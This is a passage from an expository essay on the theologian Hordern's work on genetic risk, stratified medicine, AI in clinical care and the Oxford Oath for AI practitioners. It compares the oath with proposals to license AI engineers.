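If genetic results rarely change behaviour by themselves, Hordern thinks they can at best be a catalyst for change. Pictures and absolute risks help people understand the numbers, but what they do next depends on their values and how they regard the future. Someone who believes illness is a punishment from God may see little point in screening, while someone who trusts God with the future, as the writer of Psalm 139 does, may change her habits or live with the risk without fear. Hordern also warns against guessing patients' beliefs from their religion, since beliefs vary within Christianity, Islam and Buddhism.

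This is plausible and would explain why a number alone has so little effect. But Hordern cites no trial in which patients changed their behaviour after doctors discussed the patients' values with them, though his article gives researchers a reason to run one.

### Solidarity with the riskiest and the "B patient"

The most original part of the article describes what it is like for patients to be in a risk group. A person who learns that she has a dangerous genetic variant also learns that other people have it. She may meet them in a clinical trial or an online support group. Hordern calls this fellowship among people who share a concern but hold different beliefs a "tense communion". He thinks it can free people from the idea that their risks determine who they are.

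He then extends the idea to society. Stratified medicine is expensive, and the same money might do more good in public health. Hordern looks for a moral reason to fund stratified medicine anyway, and suggests that by doing so society deliberately identifies itself with the people at highest risk. He compares this to Jesus's parable of the shepherd who leaves ninety-nine sheep to look for one that is lost.

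Hordern himself raises the main objection, admitting that stratified medicine may push patients further apart instead of drawing them together, and he calls for more research. A German patient who was unlikely to benefit from a targeted therapy said she was afraid of becoming a "B patient". Such patients are "molecularly unstratified", meaning tests have not placed them in a group for which there is a targeted treatment.

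The objection weakens the comparison with the parable more than he allows. Researchers can offer a targeted drug only where they have both a marker and a drug that matches it, and the patients who fit are not necessarily those in the most danger. A patient whose tumour nobody knows how to target is surely the lost sheep, since she may be the most likely to die, yet she may also be the last to benefit.

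Hordern and Maughan set up a project on "molecularly unstratified" patients, with support from Bowel Cancer UK and other groups, and held workshops in Oxford and Belfast in 2017. The Healthcare Values Partnership's *The 'Molecularly Unstratified' Patient* explains that patients may be unstratified because a test fails or a biopsy contains too little of the tumour, but often because scientists do not yet know how to attack the tumour's particular features. These patients receive standard treatment or supportive care, and may have to wait years or decades for anything better. Hordern, Maughan and colleagues (2017), in *The “Molecularly Unstratified” Patient*, proposed further research on how this affects patients and how the drive for personalisation affects research funding. TORCH reports that the workshops also led to policy recommendations for clinical trials.

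### Public benefit and commercial interest

Steve Sturdy, a sociologist of medicine at Edinburgh who spoke in the session that Hordern chaired in 2016, gives a less flattering account of why small groups of patients receive so much attention. In *Personalised Medicine and the Economy of Biotechnological Promise*, Sturdy (2017) thinks it is useless to try to separate hype from honest promise, because they can be told apart only in hindsight. He says the promises serve to attract money and help decide which research gets done.

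According to his history, governments from the 1970s increasingly judged science by the products and industries it created. Biotechnology companies needed investors long before they had anything to sell, so they promised profits as well as cures. Public and private goals became so closely aligned that funders came to assume commercial success was also good for the public.

Sturdy thinks the results show that they were wrong. Companies have developed new drugs for small genetic groups and charged high prices for them. Hopes of using genetic tests to prescribe old drugs such as warfarin more safely have largely gone unfulfilled. There was little good evidence that the tests helped, and manufacturers did not want fewer people taking their products. Sturdy wants public funders to support useful research even when nobody will profit from it.

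Maughan reports that imatinib, the drug that made targeted therapy famous, produced a complete response in the blood of 53 out of 54 leukaemia patients in an early trial. But he gives an average survival gain of 2.1 months across 71 targeted cancer therapies that American regulators approved between 2002 and 2014.

Hordern and Sturdy could both be partly right, since a society may care about its sickest members while companies make money from them. Their accounts differ when meeting a need is not profitable, as with the "B patient". If solidarity were the motive, she would be a priority. Sturdy's account predicts that she will be neglected, which fits her situation better. Hordern's claim works better as a standard for judging stratified medicine than as a description of it. He seems to have moved some way towards Sturdy, since in their joint paper Hordern and his colleagues warn that precision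 research is expensive and may lead people to undervalue "low hanging fruit".

### Patient data and AI in the clinic

Hordern came to health data through genomics, and he is mainly interested in how the information affects the person who receives it. The 2017 article contains almost nothing on who should own patient records, who may share them or what counts as consent. The 2016 conference included a session on data sharing, but Hordern is not among the speakers given for it in the University of Oxford's list of recordings, *The Oxford Healthcare Values Partnership*.

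The fullest treatment of AI in clinical care under Hordern's name is the chapter on innovation in *Advancing medical professionalism*. According to the acknowledgements, John Wyatt, a specialist in newborn care and medical ethics, conceived the chapter and wrote "extensive material" for it. Hordern's project helped to organise a workshop on the subject in October 2017, which both men attended. The workshop was about how machine learning would affect the standing and authority of doctors, according to TORCH's *Intelligent Technologies and Authority*.

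The chapter follows a patient from referral to treatment and considers what machines might take over at each stage. Software could take a medical history more reliably than a tired doctor, and some patients might prefer it. But taking a history is also how a doctor gets to know a patient, and a physical examination can reassure as well as inform. Tweedie and colleagues list trust, consent and privacy as unsolved problems in collecting health data by machine. They also warn that unrepresentative databases can bias results, and that doctors may follow a machine's advice when it is wrong. They expect patients will still need a "wise friend", and believe that only humans can provide compassion.

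In *Compassion in Healthcare*, Hordern takes up one of these worries, that machine learning could break up healthcare roles and remove the expectation of a compassionate relationship. If one program takes the history and another reads the scan, the doctor may spend only a few minutes explaining the result. Tweedie and colleagues also ask who would be responsible for a wrong result, since it may be impossible to find out how the machine made the mistake. They call such questions difficult but not unanswerable, and do not try to answer them.

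## Artificial intelligence and the Oxford Oath

Hordern has said little publicly about AI in his own name. In his profile for Oxford's Faculty of Theology and Religion, he says he is interested in how AI is bound up with "the formation of loves and loyalties". He lists a monograph and several edited collections under each of his other interests, political theology and healthcare, but under AI only his part in founding OCTAI and in leading the work on its Open Letter and its oath for people who build or deploy AI.

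The remark about loves and loyalties fits his 2013 book, where he argues that people learn what to care about from their neighbours and institutions. He presumably thinks that people now learn some of this from AI systems too. A teenager who gets most of her news and advice from a chatbot may come to trust it more than her teachers or her local paper, and to care about the subjects it raises most often.

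He also made a video of just over four minutes for OCTAI in October 2025. According to the description reproduced in You Tube Theology's catalogue entry, *OCTAI Network Voices* (2025), he explains how "covenants, compassion, and moral imagination" can ground commitments in AI practice. The description is in the third person and probably by OCTAI, so it indicates his themes rather than his exact views.

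His interest in covenant would explain why an oath appeals to him. An engineer's contract sets out what she owes her employer in return for pay, and it ends when she leaves. If she takes an oath, she also makes a promise to people who have paid her nothing, and it still binds her in her next job. The connection to compassion is less clear. Neither "covenant" nor "compassion" appears in the oath or the Open Letter, both of which were written by a group.

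### From the launch to the public draft

OCTAI is part of the Ian Ramsey Centre for Science and Religion, a research centre in Oxford's Faculty of Theology and Religion. The faculty's *Launch of the Oxford Collaboration on Theology and Artificial Intelligence (OCTAI)* names three leaders: Hordern, the physicist and theologian Mark Harris, and Lyndon Drake, an Anglican priest with doctorates in both AI and theology. The John Templeton Foundation, an American charity that funds research on science and religion, supported the project. The founders already planned an "Oxford Oath for AI Engineering", modelled partly on the Cambridge Declaration on Consciousness. This was an odd choice, since the declaration is a 2012 statement by scientists about consciousness in animals and contains no pledge.

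According to Drake (2026), in *Why does the world need an AI Oath?*, the idea of an oath came up after people in the AI industry asked members of the faculty for ethical guidance. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, had already proposed something similar. In *Components*, OCTAI accepts that regulations and ethical frameworks for AI already exist, but argues that an oath works at a different level. Public debate is often about human identity or AI weapons, but OCTAI wanted to start from the much smaller problems that most machine learning engineers spend their days on.

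OCTAI held two online workshops for practitioners in February and March 2025, before any theologians made proposals. OCTAI's *Plan* asked the speakers to explain their technical work, their ordinary working day and the ethical questions they found hard, without offering answers. According to Bina Nusantara University's *OCTAI Workshop 1.1*, speakers at the first workshop included a researcher from Jakarta, who discussed making medical AI easier to understand, and an engineer from Singapore, who discussed chatbots for healthcare staff.

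The theologians met in May. Jeffrey Bishop, an American philosopher with a medical degree, spoke about lessons from medicine. OCTAI lists his talk as "Oath-making as sacred bond".

The drafting workshop took place in Oxford on 22 and 23 September 2025. OCTAI planned to send participants a first draft of the oath beforehand, along with a paper on what AI practitioners could learn from the medical profession. OCTAI does not name the paper's author, but Hordern was well placed to contribute, having co-written a report on medical professionalism. Most of the 22 listed participants were academics. Only two seem to have been building AI systems in industry, and none worked for one of the largest AI companies. The shortage of industry participants is a weakness in an oath meant for practitioners, although, according to OCTAI's *Methodology*, the group later revised the text after long discussions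 with people in the industry, including some of its leaders.

In *Looking Ahead* (2025), published the week after the workshop, OCTAI called the event "a beginning, not a conclusion". The group then released a public draft for comment. It keeps the text on GitHub, a website where programmers share and revise code. In the *Oxford Oath for AI Practitioners*, OCTAI asks people to propose changes there so that others can follow the discussion. It names Drake and the machine learning researcher Jakob Zeitler as the GitHub contributors. Hordern says he co-led the development of both texts, but there is no way to tell which words are his.

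OCTAI's *Oxford Open Letter on AI* became the first part that people could sign. Drake said in June 2026 that, after hearing from people in industry, the group had decided a letter would reach more people and let it say something substantial about AI. The letter listed 97 confirmed signatories in May 2026, the latest available count.

These people have not taken the oath. Drake wants to allow some months for reflection before forming a fellowship of those who have professed it, because an oath should last a very long time. In July 2026 OCTAI's *Oxford Oath and open letter text* still described the oath as a public draft and said its profession would be formalised "in due course", so nobody could formally profess it yet.

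### The nine promises

The oath takes about a minute to read aloud. It has nine promises in three groups, followed by a commitment to uphold the oath.

| Part | What a person promises |
|---|---|
| Disposition | To be both optimistic and cautious |
| | To be humble about the work |
| | To honour human dignity |
| Vision | To make the work governable and a help to proper human judgement |
| | To align it with worthy motives and "objects of attention" |
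| | To advance the common good of humanity |
| Responsibility | To make the work appropriately truthful and describe it honestly |
| | To build with restraint, in ways that favour justice, peace and the natural world |
| | To respect human identity, enhance creativity and support dignified work |

The promise to make one's work "governable" is among the more practical ones, because it would give an engineer a reason to object to a system that nobody could properly oversee or correct. The promise about "objects of attention" is less clear. It could be about what engineers concentrate on or what their products lead other people to concentrate on. The second reading would matter to someone who designs a video feed to keep children watching, and it is close to Hordern's interest in how people come to love what they love.

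The Open Letter, which serves as the oath's preamble, states this interest more directly, saying that "the tools we form in turn form us", including our thinking and moral reasoning. Drake traces the idea to medieval theologians, who held that using a tool changes the user, for better or worse.

The oath has a religious form, which begins "In the presence of God", and a secular form, which appeals to truth and the speaker's conscience. Both also invoke the presence of witnesses, so neither is a purely private resolution. In the optional secular ending, the speaker hopes that truth and conscience will guide her. In the optional religious ending, she asks God, who gave her the will to make the promises, for the grace to keep them. The religious ending closely follows a prayer from Anglican ordination services, which both Hordern and Drake would know well.

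OCTAI is open about the Christian origin of the text. Most of its members are religious, and Christian theologians are the largest group, but OCTAI says that the Open Letter contains no specifically religious commitments. The combined text of the letter and oath opens with a verse from the Letter of James about humility and wisdom, which the version for signature omits.

The promises contain little that a secular engineer would object to, partly because they are so general. Two people can both promise to advance "the common good" while one thinks it requires faster development of AI and the other thinks it requires a pause. In the April 2026 article *Faith meets code*, Drake and Emmer de Albuquerque Green, a colleague from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, recognise this danger. They warn against imposing "a bland uniformity" on people who reason differently about morality, and write that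 religious and secular thinkers have to find their common ground instead of assuming it. Thinkers who share the oath's wording would still have to find out whether they mean the same things by it.

### The moral worth of AI systems

One sentence of the Open Letter is about the status of AI itself. It says that being intelligent does not give AI systems "equality of moral worth with humans", and it also rejects "divine-like status" for them.

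OCTAI denies that intelligence makes an AI system the moral equal of a human being. It does not say that AI systems have no moral worth, so someone could sign the letter and still believe that they have, or might one day have, some lesser status. Many people already think this way about animals. They believe it is wrong to torture a dog but would save a child first.

The sentence also leaves aside other possible grounds for moral worth. The letter does not discuss what would follow if researchers found good evidence that an AI system could suffer, in which case its claim on people would rest on its suffering. The letter's signatories commit themselves to the worth of "every natural human person", but that is compatible with giving some weight to other beings.

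Drake and Emmer de Albuquerque Green interpret the oath more strongly, saying it treats humans and their interests as more important than those of AI, whatever the reason. This interpretation is still a ranking, so it allows AI interests, if there are any, to count for something. It also goes further than the sentence in the letter, which is only about intelligence.

A good reason not to base moral worth on intelligence, though the letter does not state it, is that a person with severe dementia would then be worth less than a healthy one, and a sufficiently clever machine would be worth more than either. Hordern would surely reject this, given his concern in his healthcare work about how people treat the frail and old. But he has not published his own account of the moral status of AI, so the clause is better evidence of what OCTAI could agree on than of his full view.

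The letter's signatories accept that it can be useful to think of AI in human terms, but they want to avoid misrepresenting AI systems as human. Giving a chatbot a friendly name would probably be within the spirit of the letter, but letting lonely customers believe they are writing to a person would not.

### An illustration: a system with understated limits

Suppose an engineer works for a company that sells software to local councils. The software reads applications for housing support and marks those that seem incomplete. In her tests it makes mistakes on 2% of typed forms but 11% of handwritten ones. The sales brochure says only that it is "98% accurate", and her manager tells her to release it on Friday.

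The promise of honesty applies most directly, since she knows that the brochure will mislead the councils. But the promise covers how she describes her own work, and somebody else wrote the brochure, so she could say nothing and still keep the letter of her promise. The Open Letter makes silence harder to defend, because its signatories accept that they need to use judgement in presenting the limits of AI systems to others.

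Several other promises support the same conclusion. Council staff who don't know about the higher error rate will not know which decisions to check, so the system does little to help "proper human judgement". People who fill in forms by hand may be older or poorer than other applicants, which makes the errors a matter of justice. Caution and humility would also count against a rushed release. But she has also promised to be optimistic, and the software might get most applicants their money sooner.

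She could start by asking her manager to correct the brochure, or by adding a warning that appears whenever the software reads a handwritten form. If the manager agrees, the oath has probably worked, because it gave her a reason to speak up and some words to use.

If the manager refuses, the oath is much less help. It does not make clear whether she must refuse to release the software, or whether she may break her duty of confidentiality to warn the councils herself. She has promised "appropriate" truthfulness, but nobody has told her who decides what is appropriate. The letter's signatories promise to "exercise wisdom in giving voice to conscience" when it conflicts with the demands of their profession, but they do not promise to disobey.

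They also acknowledge that people differ widely in their power to change things or speak out. Drake considers this central, because most people who work in AI do not run companies or governments but still make moral decisions every day. It is fair to expect less from a junior engineer whose visa depends on her job than from the head of research. Yet the same passage could give almost anyone an excuse, since even a head of research can blame the board or competitors.

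It is also unclear what a promise about "my work" would cover if an AI model wrote most of the code and the engineer mainly directed and reviewed it.

### An oath without sanctions

An engineer who broke the Oxford Oath might lose her self-respect and the good opinion of her witnesses, but she would face no formal penalty, because there is no licence to revoke and no tribunal to hear a complaint. In *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, Chinmayi Sharma (2025), a law professor at Fordham University in New York, argues for both. She uses the same medical comparison as OCTAI but proposes to make AI engineering a legally regulated profession.

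Under Sharma's plan, anyone who builds commercial AI products in the United States would need a licence. Universities would teach safety and ethics as part of an AI degree, and a federal board would set detailed technical and ethical standards. Engineers who failed to meet these standards could face fines, suspension or the loss of their licence, and the people they harmed could sue them for malpractice.

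Sharma expects licensing to protect engineers from their employers as well as the public from engineers. Under licensing, the engineer could tell her manager that releasing the software with a misleading brochure might end her career, which is harder to dismiss than an appeal to conscience. If the company went ahead anyway, the required records could show who had made the decision.

Sharma's history of medicine also weakens the comparison with the Hippocratic oath. In the mid-nineteenth century, perhaps half of Harvard's medical students could not write, and some surgeons probed open wounds with bare hands after wiping their noses. American doctors won public trust through licences, longer courses, harder examinations and common standards. The Hippocratic oath was already more than two thousand years old, so its existence had not been enough. Drake admires the oath for lasting so long, but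 its survival shows that people valued it, not that it made doctors better.

The nine promises in the Oxford Oath also don't include one to be competent or to keep one's skills up to date, unless humility implies it. Sharma describes the hundreds of AI tools that developers rushed out during the Covid-19 pandemic. A review of 62 models for diagnosing the disease or predicting its course found none fit for clinical use, often because of basic errors in training or testing, though many of the developers probably meant well. Leaving out competence is surprising in an oath that takes medicine as its model, and OCTAI could easily correct this while the text is still a draft.

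Drake sees a different purpose for an oath, which is to create an ethos, "in some ways bottom up", that would help people at every level of AI work think about their moral decisions and might eventually influence the rest of society. Drake was answering a question about the impact of the research, not responding to Sharma, but the answer does meet part of the objection. A rule against misleading brochures cannot cover every case, and somebody first has to notice that a brochure is misleading and care about it.

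The two approaches are compatible. Sharma also wants a culture of social responsibility, and expects formal institutions to help create one. Licensing has problems, as Sharma admits: medical boards often lack the money to enforce their standards, established professionals can use licences to keep out competitors, and the process could take years. An oath could also reach academic researchers and open-source developers, whom Sharma would exempt from licensing, and engineers in Jakarta or Singapore, over whom an American licence would have little authority.

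It would have to reach many more of them than it has so far. An ethos depends on many people sharing it, and 97 signatures on a letter are very few for such a large industry. Ten colleagues who have made the same promise in front of one another are harder to ignore than one engineer who objects to a brochure. The planned fellowship could therefore matter if it helps its members support each other at work. Companies may also praise the oath and carry on as before. Kelvin Chong, a theologian in Singapore, gave a talk on avoiding this kind of "ethics washing" at OCTAI's May workshop.

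OCTAI treats the benefit as unproven and can only "hypothesise" that attention to values and vocation will lead developers to give virtues more weight. It plans to ask practitioners how well the oath works once some of them have taken it. For now, Sharma has the better argument about how to stop an employer who is determined to mislead customers. The oath is more promising as help for people who want to act well but are unsure how to begin.

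### God and the Machine

Hordern's next AI project, God and the Machine, is a three-year academic research project that begins in December 2026 with £1.6 million from the John Templeton Foundation. Drake is the principal investigator, according to *University of Oxford awarded a £1.6m John Templeton Foundation grant*, from Oxford's Faculty of Theology and Religion. Hordern is one of four co-investigators, with Harris, the theologian Andrew Davison and Tim Middleton.

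The project has two streams of work. In the first, researchers will run experiments on how large language models, the systems behind chatbots, interpret theological texts. The models have never taken part in the life that such texts describe. A model can produce a fluent paragraph on a psalm of grief, for example, without having lost anyone, and the project's leaders believe this makes it a different kind of interpreter from a human reader.

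The second stream, on influence and formation, will examine how AI systems are already changing what people want and what they think they know, and how these systems affect the formation of political loyalties. Oxford's Faculty of Theology and Religion does not assign the co-investigators to particular streams, but this one closely matches the interest in loves and loyalties that Hordern describes in his profile. The project is recruiting a half-time researcher in political theology and AI science. If Hordern works on this stream, it may lead to the first substantial account of AI under his own name.
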